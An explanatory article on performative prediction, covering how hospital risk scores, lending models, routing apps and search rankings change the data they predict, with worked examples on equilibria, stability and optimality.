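# Predictors that steer the systems they predict, and why their training data is often collected with the policy switched off

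## How a prediction changes what it predicts

Banks, hospitals, schools and websites use statistical models to predict what people will do, or what will happen to them, and then act on the predictions. A bank that expects a default raises the interest rate. A hospital that expects a complication starts a treatment. The action alters the outcome, which often ends up in the records used to train the next version of the model. Weather forecasting is the usual contrast, since a forecast of rain does not make it rain. Machine-learning researchers call the subject performative prediction. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologise", carries out an act instead of describing one.

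A *predictor* is a learned model that estimates an outcome from observed features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. A *policy* is the rule that turns those estimates into actions, such as "treat if the risk score is above 20%". The *system* is what the actions affect, such as a ward full of patients or a road network. A *feedback loop* exists when a prediction changes actions, the actions change the system, and the changed system supplies later inputs or training data. An *equilibrium* is a state that persists once reached. The term can describe either a system or a model under retraining, and the distinction matters because a ward can settle into a steady routine under a model that the next retraining would change.

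The standard formulation of machine learning leaves out such a loop because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction*, it assumes that the process generating the data stays the same whatever model is deployed. Inside a feedback loop, the relationship between features and outcomes can become *non-stationary*, meaning that it changes over time and a model fitted earlier no longer fits. One response is to look for *policy-free data*, which are collected while the policy under study is not acting. These data still reflect ordinary practice, such as doctors treating patients without a risk score. Data collected while the policy is acting are *on-policy*.

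### One round in a hospital

Suppose a hospital has a model that scores patients' risk of a serious complication. One group of patients, identical in every feature the model uses, has a 50% risk without a certain treatment and a 10% risk with it. Nobody in this group got the treatment before the score existed, so the policy-free records show a 50% complication rate. A model fitted to those records correctly gives each of these patients a score of 50%.

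The hospital now adopts a policy under which a patient's chance of treatment equals the score. (No real ward would draw lots like this, but doctors who treat more readily as the score rises come to something similar on average.) Out of 100 such patients, 50 get the treatment and 5 of them have the complication. The other 50 go without, and 25 of them have it. That makes 30 complications where the scores implied 50. For any score *s*, the observed risk is

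0.5 × (1 − *s*) + 0.1 × *s* = 0.5 − 0.4*s*,

which comes to 30% when *s* is 50%.

An auditor who compares scores with outcomes will conclude that the model overstates risk by 20 percentage points, even though the risk of an untreated patient has not changed. If the hospital refits the model on the new records without correcting for the treatment (a practice known as *naive updating*), this group's score drops to 30%. That figure reflects the mixture of care the patients received. It is much too low as an estimate of the risk without treatment, which is what a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to treat.

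Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a more realistic example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A model forecasts that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the forecast is recorded as a false alarm. They conclude that the models whose forecasts lead to the most successful treatment may show the lowest accuracy after deployment.

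### The routes back into the data

In the hospital, the prediction affected the data by changing the outcome. Predictions can also affect data in other ways, which cause different kinds of damage. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five types of feedback loop by which step of the decision process the decision feeds back into. In that process, a person enters the pool of candidates, has real characteristics, shows measured features, receives a prediction and a decision, and produces an outcome that may or may not join the training set. The researchers checked the five types against 27 papers, many of them about fairness.

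Pagan and colleagues use lending as their example of a loop through the *outcome*. A borrower with a high predicted risk gets a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They add that this is a loop only if someone later uses the outcome to train or validate a model, because otherwise the changed outcome never affects the model.

A decision can also change the *features*. Pagan and colleagues distinguish a change in the person from a change in the measurement. A news recommender that keeps showing one kind of article may shift a reader's opinions, which is a change in the person. A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score, which is a change in the measurement, because the score is only a proxy for the ability to repay. The distinction matters most when people respond strategically. A student who studies harder to meet a college's published criteria may arrive better prepared,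 while a student who only drills for the entrance test raises only the test score, so a given score now indicates less preparation than it used to. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a synthesis of 84 works on the subject, gives a hospital example in which a patient who knows that "high-risk" people receive extra follow-up care may exaggerate symptoms in the discharge interview.

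A prediction can also affect which outcomes get recorded. A lender observes repayment only for people who got loans, and an employer observes skills only for the candidates it hired. Because the earlier model's decisions determine which cases get a label, the training set can become less representative even if neither the world nor anyone's behaviour changes.

A predictor can also change who stays in the population it predicts. Speech-recognition products tend to work less well for non-native speakers, some of whom stop using them. The products then collect speech mostly from native speakers and get even worse for everyone else. This deterioration is hard to detect because the people it affects have left. Pagan and colleagues simulated a similar loop on a recommendation platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size. Users who did not get a recommendation left, and each replacement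 was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. After 10,000 steps, the group with less initial interest in the recommended item had shrunk from 504 users to 89, and it stayed there. The result depends heavily on the replacement rule, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate the size of the effect on any real platform.

Finally, a prediction can change what it predicts by changing the state of a *shared system*. Some emergency rooms publish their expected waiting times online, which *Managing Information in Queues* (2016) describes as a way to show patients where there is spare capacity. A short posted wait attracts patients, and their arrival lengthens the wait. *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) notes that managers use such announcements to influence whether customers join a queue or leave. Car navigation works the same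 way. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, drivers leaving a concert all see the same "fastest" side road and make it slow by taking it. Pagan and colleagues follow one individual at a time, so their scheme has no separate place for queues. Queues deserve one because a patient's wait depends on the forecasts everybody else received, which details about that patient can't account for.

The routes often operate together. A lending model can affect whether borrowers repay, what their credit scores are, whose repayments the lender sees, and who applies.

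### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A prediction is *self-fulfilling* if it makes the predicted outcome more likely and *self-defeating* (or "self-negating") if it makes that outcome less likely. The hospital's score is self-defeating, since each extra point on the score lowers the observed risk by 0.4 of a point. Fybish and Susnjak give a clinical example of each kind. In the self-defeating case, a high predicted risk of readmission prompts a follow-up visit that prevents the readmission. The self-fulfilling case is a high predicted risk of death that prompts doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

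Balcarcel and colleagues describe an imaginary hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe respiratory failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Such patients therefore don't receive ECMO, and they die. Retraining the model on the next five years of records lowers the prediction to 0%. If ECMO has improved since the first model was trained, the new records cannot show it, because nobody in this group received ECMO.

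Whether a prediction fulfils or defeats itself depends on the policy at least as much as on the predictor. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) notes that clinicians sometimes treat the patients with the worst prospects more aggressively, as with cholesterol-lowering drugs, and sometimes reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients with good prospects. If the example hospital adopted the second approach, setting the chance of treatment at 100% minus the score, the observed risk would become 0.1 + 0.4*s*, and the same predictor would be self-fulfilling. When people read a forecast and decide for themselves, the effect depends on what they want. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) contrasts traffic jams, where each driver hopes to do the opposite of everyone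 else, with bank runs, where each depositor wants to do what the others are doing.

Many writers call self-fulfilling loops "positive" and self-defeating loops "negative". These labels can be confusing because in systems theory a positive loop amplifies its input, but elsewhere, as Pagan and colleagues complain, "negative" often just means harmful.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

Data also drift for reasons unrelated to the model, as populations age, treatments improve, and hospitals change how they record things. Fybish and Susnjak call these shifts exogenous, and call shifts caused by deploying the model endogenous. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* treats treatment prompted by a model as a particularly difficult case of the general problem that clinical models go out of date.

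The two kinds of shift can leave identical records. Suppose the complication rate in the example group had fallen from 50% to 30% because every patient now routinely gets a new antibiotic. Then 30% would be the risk under ordinary care, and it would be right to refit the model. But refitting is a mistake when the rate falls because doctors acted on the score. An analyst who has only features and outcomes cannot tell which has happened. A record of who received which treatment, and why, would help a good deal.

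Endogenous shifts can be covariate shifts or concept shifts. If a triage model changes which patients turn up but the link between symptoms and illness stays the same, only the distribution of the features changes, which is a covariate shift. If follow-up visits prevent readmissions, the link between features and outcome changes, which is a concept shift, and the old model is now wrong about patients whose features are the same as before.

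### Whether a public forecast can come true

Economists argued over this problem decades before machine learning existed. In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting could not succeed using economic theory and statistics. He reasoned that any forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that would change the predicted outcome.

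The reply came in 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. All three accepted that a public forecast changes the outcome, but asked whether some forecast might still equal the outcome it brings about.

Their argument can be shown on a graph with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome that follows it on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Each possible forecast leads to some outcome, and together these points form a curve from the left edge of the graph to the right edge. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve must start on or above this diagonal, because no outcome is below 0, and end on or below it, because no outcome is above 1. If the curve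 has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true after publication. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, gives the same result for several forecasts at once.

The hospital's curve is the straight line 0.5 − 0.4*s*, which falls from 50% to 10%. It crosses the diagonal where *s* = 0.5 − 0.4*s*, at about 35.7%. If the hospital gives every patient in the group that score, about 36 in 100 get the treatment and about 36 in 100 have the complication.

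So Morgenstern was wrong to think that a correct public forecast is impossible in principle, at least where the curve is unbroken. But a common kind of treatment rule can break it. If the hospital instead treats patients only when their score is above 20%, any score up to 20% leads to a 50% risk and any higher score to a 10% risk. The curve jumps over the diagonal, so no score matches the risk it leads to. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

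The 1954 proofs also gave no method for finding the forecast. Palacio-Vera stresses that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster would have to know the whole curve, including how far people will believe the announcement. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removed much of this difficulty for predictions that affect outcomes but not features. He proved that an algorithm can efficiently learn suitable predictions from observed outcomes, without knowing the curve in advance and even if the curve jumps. The method works by making the predictions partly random. Under the 20% rule, the hospital could give a quarter of the group a score of exactly 20% and the rest a score slightly above 20%. The average score and the average risk would then both be about 20%.

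That example also shows that "correct" scores may be a poor guide to risk. The scores match the outcomes on average, yet the patients with the marginally lower score have five times the risk of the others. Perdomo's guarantee can require far more than matching averages, but he also constructed a case in which predictions pass every test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, although other predictors would do much better. A forecast can also come true and still be a poor one to act on. The example hospital has about 36 complications per 100 patients with the self-confirming score of 35.7%, but 30 with the score of 50%, which appears wrong when checked against the hospital's own records.

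## How acting on forecasts pushes a system off its equilibrium

A forecast can unsettle a system even if nobody retrains the model behind it. Road traffic is a good example because each driver's travel time depends on where the other drivers go. In a *Wardrop equilibrium*, which John Wardrop described in 1952, every route in use takes equally long and no unused route is quicker, so no driver can gain by switching. This state is an equilibrium of the system as long as the inflow of traffic stays constant, but it does not always give the shortest average journey.

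### Two roads and one forecast

Suppose 1,000 drivers commute each morning on one of two roads, A and B. Each road takes 10 minutes plus 0.02 minutes for every driver on it. With 500 drivers on each, both roads take 20 minutes, and anyone who switched would arrive slightly later.

Now 400 of the drivers start to follow an app that names the road it predicts will be faster, while the other 600 continue to split evenly. The named road gets 700 drivers and takes 24 minutes. The other gets 300 and takes 16. Each morning after that, the app names the road that was faster the day before, so its users switch to that road and make it the slower one. The app is wrong every day, and its users always spend 24 minutes driving, while the other drivers average 20.

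The app's rule, that yesterday's faster road will be faster today, might have looked excellent on data collected with the app switched off. Imagine that roadworks add 3 minutes to road A for several months and that drivers, out of habit, still split evenly. Road A takes 23 minutes and road B takes 20 every day, so the rule is always right. Once 400 drivers follow it, B takes 24 minutes and A takes 19. The next day the app recommends A because it was faster, and A takes 27 minutes while B takes 16. The rule fails because it worked only while drivers ignored the difference between the roads, and the app ended that habit.

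Whether the rule works depends on the number of followers. Each one slows the road the app names by 0.02 minutes relative to the other road. With 100 followers, B is still a minute faster than A and the rule works. With 150 the roads tie, and with more than that the rule fails. A developer who tests the app on a small group of drivers could therefore get good results that disappear on general release. The same can happen with any resource that slows down as it fills, including a language model that a program picks because it looks idle.

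### Swings that do not die out

Commuters in this example choose once a day, whereas a navigation app can redirect a driver at any junction. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, studied how this rerouting affects stability. Their model tracks the amount of traffic on each highway and the share of drivers who take each exit from a junction. An exit's share grows while it offers a quicker journey than the average and shrinks while it offers a slower one. Earlier work had mostly assumed that drivers revise their routes much more slowly than traffic moves.

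They proved that the model has an equilibrium whenever the inflow is below the network's capacity, and that a network that starts in a Wardrop equilibrium stays there. After a small disturbance, the traffic stays close to the equilibrium but need not return to it.

Their simplest example has two identical parallel highways, both congested. Let *r* be the share of arriving drivers who take the first highway, *z* the amount by which traffic on the second exceeds traffic on the first, and *λ* the inflow. Then

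d*z*/d*t* = *λ*(1 − 2*r*)

d*r*/d*t* = *r*(1 − *r*)*z*.

If the second highway is fuller, *z* is positive and more and more drivers choose the first. This evens out the traffic, but when the two highways are equally full, most arriving drivers are still choosing the first. The first highway then becomes fuller, and the process runs in reverse.

The quantity ½*z*² − *λ* ln(*r*(1 − *r*)) stays constant, so the traffic traces a closed loop and never settles. (The paper's version of this formula has a sign error in the logarithms.) Bianchin and Pasqualetti call these loops limit cycles, but strictly speaking a limit cycle attracts or repels nearby paths, and here every starting point has its own loop. An accident that pushes the traffic further out of balance would therefore make the swings larger, and they would stay larger until something else disturbed the traffic.

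When the highways are not congested, the fuller one empties faster, which damps the oscillation until it dies out. This damping disappears when both are congested, because each then discharges at its maximum rate however much traffic is waiting. A lasting oscillation also appeared in a simulated network of seven highways with unlimited capacity, so congestion is not the only cause.

Their remedy is to control how quickly drivers react, which an app could do by choosing how often to update its suggestions. If every reaction were slowed by the same factor, traffic on the two congested highways would still cycle, only more slowly. In the version they simulated, drivers react more strongly the further travel times rise above their equilibrium values, and not at all when no travel time exceeds its equilibrium value. The seven-highway network settled under this rule. The proof assumes that a road's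 outflow keeps rising with its travel time, which is not true of a saturated highway. The app would also have to know the equilibrium travel times.

The researchers found that their model reasonably matched sensor readings from two westbound freeways in Southern California on 6 March 2020. A single day's data cannot show that apps caused the variation.

Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) proved in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* that traffic on two routes always settles into the same equilibrium if the share of drivers choosing each route depends directly on current travel times. The share then adjusts as soon as the times do, so the overshoot described above cannot build up. But when many drivers use the app and follow it closely, average travel time at that equilibrium can rise, and some traffic may have to queue at the entrance to the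 routes even though together they could carry all of it.

### What people do with traffic information

In *Volatile Decision Dynamics*, Helbing, Schönhof and Kern (2002) had nine players choose repeatedly between two alternatives. When *n*₁ players chose the first and *n*₂ chose the second, each player on the first earned 34 − 4*n*₁ points and each player on the second earned 28 − 6*n*₂. At equilibrium, six players choose the first and three choose the second, and everyone earns 10 points. The players did not know these formulas, or even that crowding reduced the payoff.

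The experiment ran for 2,500 rounds, in five phases of 500. In the first phase, players saw only their own payoff. In the second, they saw the payoffs of both alternatives, similar to traffic news on the radio. In the third, they saw their own payoff and what they would have earned by switching. The last two phases kept this information but varied the payoffs over time, and in the fifth each player also got a personal recommendation.

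On average the groups came close to the equilibrium, but players kept switching after reaching it. Calm periods typically ended when one player switched and others reacted, usually more of them than were needed to restore the equilibrium. Players who switched earned less on average than those who stayed put.

The information in the third phase reduced switching and raised average payoffs three times as much as the radio-style information had. The payoff formulas help explain why. At the equilibrium, a player who sees that both alternatives pay 10 has little reason to stay with the current one. But a seventh player on the first alternative would lower its payoff to 6, and a fourth player on the second would lower its payoff to 4, so a player who sees 6 or 4 for the other alternative has a reason to stay.

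With personal recommendations, only as many players were advised to move as were needed to restore the balance, and the group overreacted least. Players followed about 92% of the recommendations to stay but were less willing to follow recommendations to move, especially when these had proved unreliable. Their refusals made the recommendations even less reliable. In another test, Helbing and colleagues charged for the advice. Few players bought it, and the group did worse. Because the same nine people went through all five phases, practice may explain some of the improvement, but further experiments with different players supported the same conclusions.

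Variety among drivers also seems to help keep traffic near an even split. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran a two-road game in which an even split gives everyone a 60-minute journey. Six groups of 20 people saw the previous day's travel times. Another six groups saw a tip naming the less crowded road, with a warning that other drivers might follow it. Journeys averaged about 62 minutes under both conditions. Some people consistently took the road that had been less crowded, and others consistently avoided it.

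Groups of 50 AI agents built on the same GPT model behaved much more uniformly. Without a shared report, almost all of them changed roads every morning, and journeys averaged 96 minutes. The tip alone brought the average down to 64, but adding the warning raised it to 95, with about 96% of agents on the same road. Many of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching. When the split was 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, yet agents seldom did. So a shared forecast can hold traffic away from its equilibrium as well as make it swing. The size of the effect depends on the model. Agents from two other model families also avoided the tipped road more after the warning, but they did not settle almost entirely on the other road.

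### Forecasts that allow for the response

A forecaster who knows how drivers will react can build the reaction into the forecast. Return to the roadworks, and suppose that the app posts the number of minutes by which A will be slower than B. For every minute posted, 20 app users who would have taken A take B instead. This narrows the gap by 0.8 minutes, so

actual gap = 3 − 0.8 × posted gap.

If the app posts the pre-launch gap of 3 minutes between the roads' travel times, the actual gap turns out to be 0.6 minutes. If it posts about 1.67 minutes, the forecast comes true. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon looked for this kind of point, where the forecast matches the outcome, in their work on public forecasts.

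Across a road network, queues on one road affect traffic on the next, and drivers can change routes on the way. *Machine-Learned Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (Graf, Harks and colleagues, 2021) defines a *dynamic prediction equilibrium* for this setting. It is a course of traffic in which every driver, at every junction, takes a road that the current forecast puts on a quickest route, while the forecasts depend on the queues that these choices create. Unlike an "equilibrium" as the term is used elsewhere, it allows the traffic to keep changing. The forecasts only have to be consistent with what drivers do, so they may be inaccurate.

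They proved that such an equilibrium exists if the predictor uses only past data, its forecast changes only slightly when the observed queues change slightly, and it never predicts that a driver could leave a road earlier by entering it later.

The second condition matters for the same reason as the unbroken curve in the hospital example. Graf and colleagues construct a case with two roads and two units of traffic arriving every minute. The first road takes 1 minute plus any queue and can pass one unit of traffic per minute. The second takes 2 minutes and has ample room. The predictor predicts the wait on the first road correctly while it is under a minute, but predicts 2 minutes for any longer wait. At first everyone takes the first road. When the wait there reaches one minute, the road's predicted travel time jumps from 2 minutes to 3, so everyone should switch to the second road. The queue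 then shortens, the forecast drops below 2 minutes, and everyone should switch back. No division of the traffic is consistent with the forecasts. If the predictor always gave the true wait, both roads would take 2 minutes when the wait reached one minute, and an even split would then hold the queue steady.

Even a predictor that meets all three conditions can lead to poor traffic. For example, a predictor that assumes every queue will keep its current length meets them, but in some networks it makes drivers circle forever as they keep switching routes. Perfect foresight would prevent this circling, but no real predictor has it.

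In *Stochastic Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, Graf, Harks and Markl (2024) showed that a unique equilibrium exists if the predictions contain suitably well-behaved random error. The error makes drivers perceive slightly different travel times, so a small change in conditions leads some of them, rather than all of them, to change route.

The 2021 study also used linear regression to train a predictor on simulated traffic in which drivers assumed that queues would stay constant. On a small artificial network, this predictor gave shorter average journeys than the simpler predictors. On road maps of Sioux Falls and central Tokyo, it did about as well as most of them. But in those two tests very few simulated drivers used the learned predictor, and nearly all the others behaved as they had in the training data, so the tests did not measure what would happen if most drivers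 followed it.

### Evidence from real roads

Simulations with real route recommendations suggest that the number of drivers using them matters outside the two-road example too. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated three cities with routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. In light traffic, the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but as more drivers did, the reduction shrank, disappeared or became an increase. The paper also cites a more favourable simulation of Salt Lake City by Google Maps, in which the company's routing cut travel time by an average of 6.5%.

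*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports on a six-month field experiment that Google ran in ten US cities. On some days Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested road segments in each city if another route took a similar time. On other days it routed them normally. Whole cities alternated between the two, which makes sense because diverting one driver also speeds up other drivers' journeys, and comparing individual trips on the same day would miss that effect.

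Fewer than 2% of trips got a different route. Median speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% across all the affected segments, including those that took the diverted traffic. This is good evidence that normal app routing leaves some avoidable congestion and that redirecting a few drivers can reduce it. It is little evidence about traffic without navigation apps, because the app gave advice on every day of the trial. The frequent alternation also left drivers little time to adapt, for instance by returning to a highway that had become faster.

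### Data from a system that has not settled

The meaning of a system's data depends on how long the system takes to adapt. Suppose the roadworks app does not know how drivers will respond and posts the previous day's gap. Starting from 3 minutes, the gap on successive days is 0.6, 2.5, 1.0, 2.2 and 1.2 minutes, and it takes 12 days to come within a tenth of a minute of its final value of 1.67. If slightly more users reacted to each posted minute, so that the 0.8 in the formula became 0.95, settling would take 53 days. If 40 users reacted to each posted minute instead of 20, the 0.8 would become 1.6 and the gap would never settle. A forecast of 1.15 minutes would still come true, but posting the previous day's gap would move the gap away from that value until all 400 users were moving together and the old swing returned.

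Records from the first week after launch therefore describe neither the old traffic, with its steady 3-minute gap, nor the new traffic, with its steady gap of 1.67. A model fitted to them would learn that a wide gap today means a narrow one tomorrow. That is true only while the traffic is settling. (Refitting the app's predictor on such records can add another oscillation, this time in the model.)

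Ezaki and colleagues recorded a transition of this kind. When agents received the tip with the warning, about 4% took the previously less crowded road. After the researchers replaced the message with plain travel times, 96% to 100% took it in the first round, so the crowd moved to the other road. In groups that had received plain travel times from the start, an average of about 70% took it. An analyst who had data only from the first round after the change would greatly overestimate how strongly the agents normally respond to travel times.

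People can take much longer. Helbing and colleagues noticed their players learning to stay at the equilibrium only after about 800 rounds, and the researchers expected larger groups to need more. At one choice per working day, 800 rounds would be about three years of commuting, and roads and drivers would change for other reasons in that time.

Waiting for a system to settle before collecting data is therefore sensible where settling takes days, but may be impossible where it takes years. Waiting also loses information. Once the gap between the two roads has settled at 1.67 minutes, the app posts the same number every day, so the records no longer show how drivers would respond to a different one. That information is in the records from the first two weeks, when the posted number was still changing.

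## Performative prediction: a model that chooses its own data

Each example so far had its own formula for how the system responds to a prediction, such as 0.5 − 0.4*s* for the hospital's complication rate. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) replaced such formulas with one general object in "Performative Prediction", the paper that founded the field. They then asked what it means for a model to be good when deploying it changes the data it has to perform on.

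### Stable models and optimal models

θ (theta) stands for all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model with those parameters. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the model's predictions don't affect the data, and the problem is ordinary machine learning.

The map doesn't specify why the data change. Loan applicants may be gaming the model, which is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the data can also change without anyone manipulating anything, as with the crowded side road after the concert.

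A loss scores each prediction against the outcome, for instance by the squared difference between them. Write R(φ, θ) for the expected loss of model φ on the data that deploying model θ produces. The framework's main definitions can then be stated briefly:

- The *performative risk* of θ is R(θ, θ), its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces.
- θ is *performatively stable* if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(φ, θ) for every model φ. No other model does better on the data that θ produces, so retraining on those data gives θ again.
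- θ is *performatively optimal* if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(φ, φ) for every model φ. Here each model faces the data that it would itself produce, and none has a lower performative risk than θ.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. An analyst can deploy the model, collect data and see whether retraining changes it. To check optimality, the analyst would have to know how every other model would perform if deployed, without data from those deployments. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data collected under a stable model provide no evidence against it, even if a better model exists.

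A stable model resembles the self-confirming forecasts of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, but its predictions only have to be the best that this type of model can make on the data the stable model produces. They don't have to come true. For example, a stable model that uses only a patient's age may still be badly wrong about many patients.

### The biased coin

The 2020 paper illustrates the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A feature *X* is either 1 or −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is 0.5 + θ*X*, and the actual chance is

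0.5 + μ*X* + εθ*X*.

Here μ is the part of the bias that does not depend on the model, and ε is the strength of the feedback. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, a toss with *X* = 1 has a 70% chance of heads without feedback. With feedback, each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% raises that chance by 0.1 percentage points.

Training on data without feedback gives θ = μ = 0.2. This model predicts a 70% chance of heads, but deploying it raises the chance to 72%. The stable model correctly predicts the chance of heads that results from its own deployment, so θ = μ + εθ. Solving for θ gives μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.222.

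The optimal model minimises the performative risk. With squared error as the loss, this comes to

0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.8θ²,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when *X* = 1 | Actual chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
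| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by 2.5 percentage points and still has the lowest loss. If the actual chance is *p* and the prediction is *f*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *f*)². The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the coin's randomness and shrinks as *p* moves away from 50%. The term (*p* − *f*)² is the penalty for predicting the wrong chance. Raising the prediction slightly above the stable one makes the coin less random, and the penalty is negligible at first because it grows with the square of the error. At θ = 0.25, the penalty adds about 0.0006 to the loss, but the reduced randomness lowers it by about 0.0012.

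When *X* = −1, the same model predicts 25% and the actual chance is 27.5%, so it is overconfident in both directions. If the feedback were self-defeating, with ε = −0.1, the optimal model would be underconfident, predicting 66.7% for a coin with a 68.3% chance of heads, because a lower prediction would make the coin more predictable.

These differences are small because the feedback is weak. With ε = 0.25, the optimal model would predict 90% for a coin that comes up heads 80% of the time.

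### How strongly the data respond

Perdomo and colleagues measure the strength of feedback by how far the data move when the model changes. They use the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, also known as the earth mover's distance. If two distributions are two piles of earth, the distance between them is the least work that would turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. A distribution map is *ε-sensitive* if

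W₁(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − φ‖

for every pair of models, where ‖θ − φ‖ is the ordinary distance between their parameters. A small change in the model can then cause only a small change in the data.

In the coin example, raising θ from 0.2 to 0.25 changes 0.5% of the tosses with *X* = 1 from tails to heads, and 0.5% of those with *X* = −1 from heads to tails. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, so the data move by 0.005, which is 0.1 times the change in θ. The ε in the coin's formula is therefore also its sensitivity. The hospital's rule of treating only patients who score above 20% is not ε-sensitive for any ε, because any increase in the score from 20%, however small, cuts the complication rate by 40 percentage points.

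Jumps like this can leave a problem with no stable model. In another example from the paper, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then flips the prediction between 0 and 1 forever. The problem still has an optimal model, which predicts 0.5 and is off by 0.5. Any other prediction is off by more.

If the map is ε-sensitive and the loss is well behaved, every stable model is close to every optimal one. The distance between their parameters is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. So when feedback is weak, a developer who finds a stable model has nearly found an optimal one. (Sensitivity also helps determine whether repeated retraining settles.)

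Developers rarely know ε, and its value depends on the units of the features and parameters, so it is hard to compare across problems. It also suits neural networks poorly, because two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions and should then have the same effect on the world. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a version that measures the difference between the models' predictions rather than their parameters.

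### Learning and steering

A developer can lower performative risk in two ways. *Learning* means fitting the model better to the current data. *Steering* means moving the data to where the model's loss is lower. If θ is the model in use, the performative risk of a replacement φ splits into

R(φ, φ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(φ, φ) − R(φ, θ)].

Ordinary learning minimizes only R(φ, θ), the replacement's loss on current data. The bracketed term is the change in that loss when deploying the replacement shifts the data.

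Suppose the stable coin model is in use and a developer considers switching to the optimal one. On current data, the optimal model has a loss of 0.2014, which is worse than the 0.2006 of the model in use. Deploying it shifts the data and brings its loss down to 0.2000. The whole improvement comes from steering, and a developer who tested models only on existing records would reject the better one. (Whether a predictor would find such gains without anyone intending it depends on the training method.)

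The gains from steering also depend on the predictor's reach, such as how many drivers follow an app. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call one measure of this reach *performative power*. It is the most that a firm could change the average participant's data by changing its algorithm. A firm with no performative power can only learn from the data, not steer it, much as a small farmer has to accept the market price. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and competition between two firms with interchangeable services removes it entirely.

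In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power in web search. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged some results pages before displaying them. Over five months, this produced about 45,600 usable clicks. Swapping the top two Google results cut the click rate of the original top result from 43% to 24%. When moved to third place, it lost more than half its clicks. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and shown alongside advertisements and boxes. These figures are lower bounds on Google's performative power, because Google could make larger changes than the extension did.

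Whichever result appeared first got the most clicks on average. In a system that ranked results by clicks, the data would therefore have supported any of the orders tested, so all of them were close to performatively stable. Relevance seems to have mattered too, because Google's own top choice got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there. The participants were the researchers' personal contacts, not a random sample, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in Britain, so the rough size of the effect is credible. There is much less evidence on Bing, from about 600 searches.

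### Populations with a memory

A distribution map has only one input, the model, so deploying the same model in March and in November must produce the same data, whatever models were deployed before. The basic framework therefore assumes that people's response to a given model never changes, that the system has settled before anyone collects data, and that nothing else is changing the data. Commuters who take years to adjust to a forecast would violate the second assumption.

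Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a *transition map*, whose inputs are the deployed model and the current state of the population. In one simple version,

new distribution = (1 − δ) × current distribution + δ × D(θ),

so the data move a fraction δ of the way towards D(θ) in each round.

Suppose doctors in the example hospital adopt the score gradually, with δ = 0.25 per month. A score of 50% will eventually lower the complication rate from 50% to 30%. But the rate is 45% after one month and about 41% after two, and it takes 11 months to come within one percentage point of 30%. An auditor who checked after the first month would see only a quarter of the effect.

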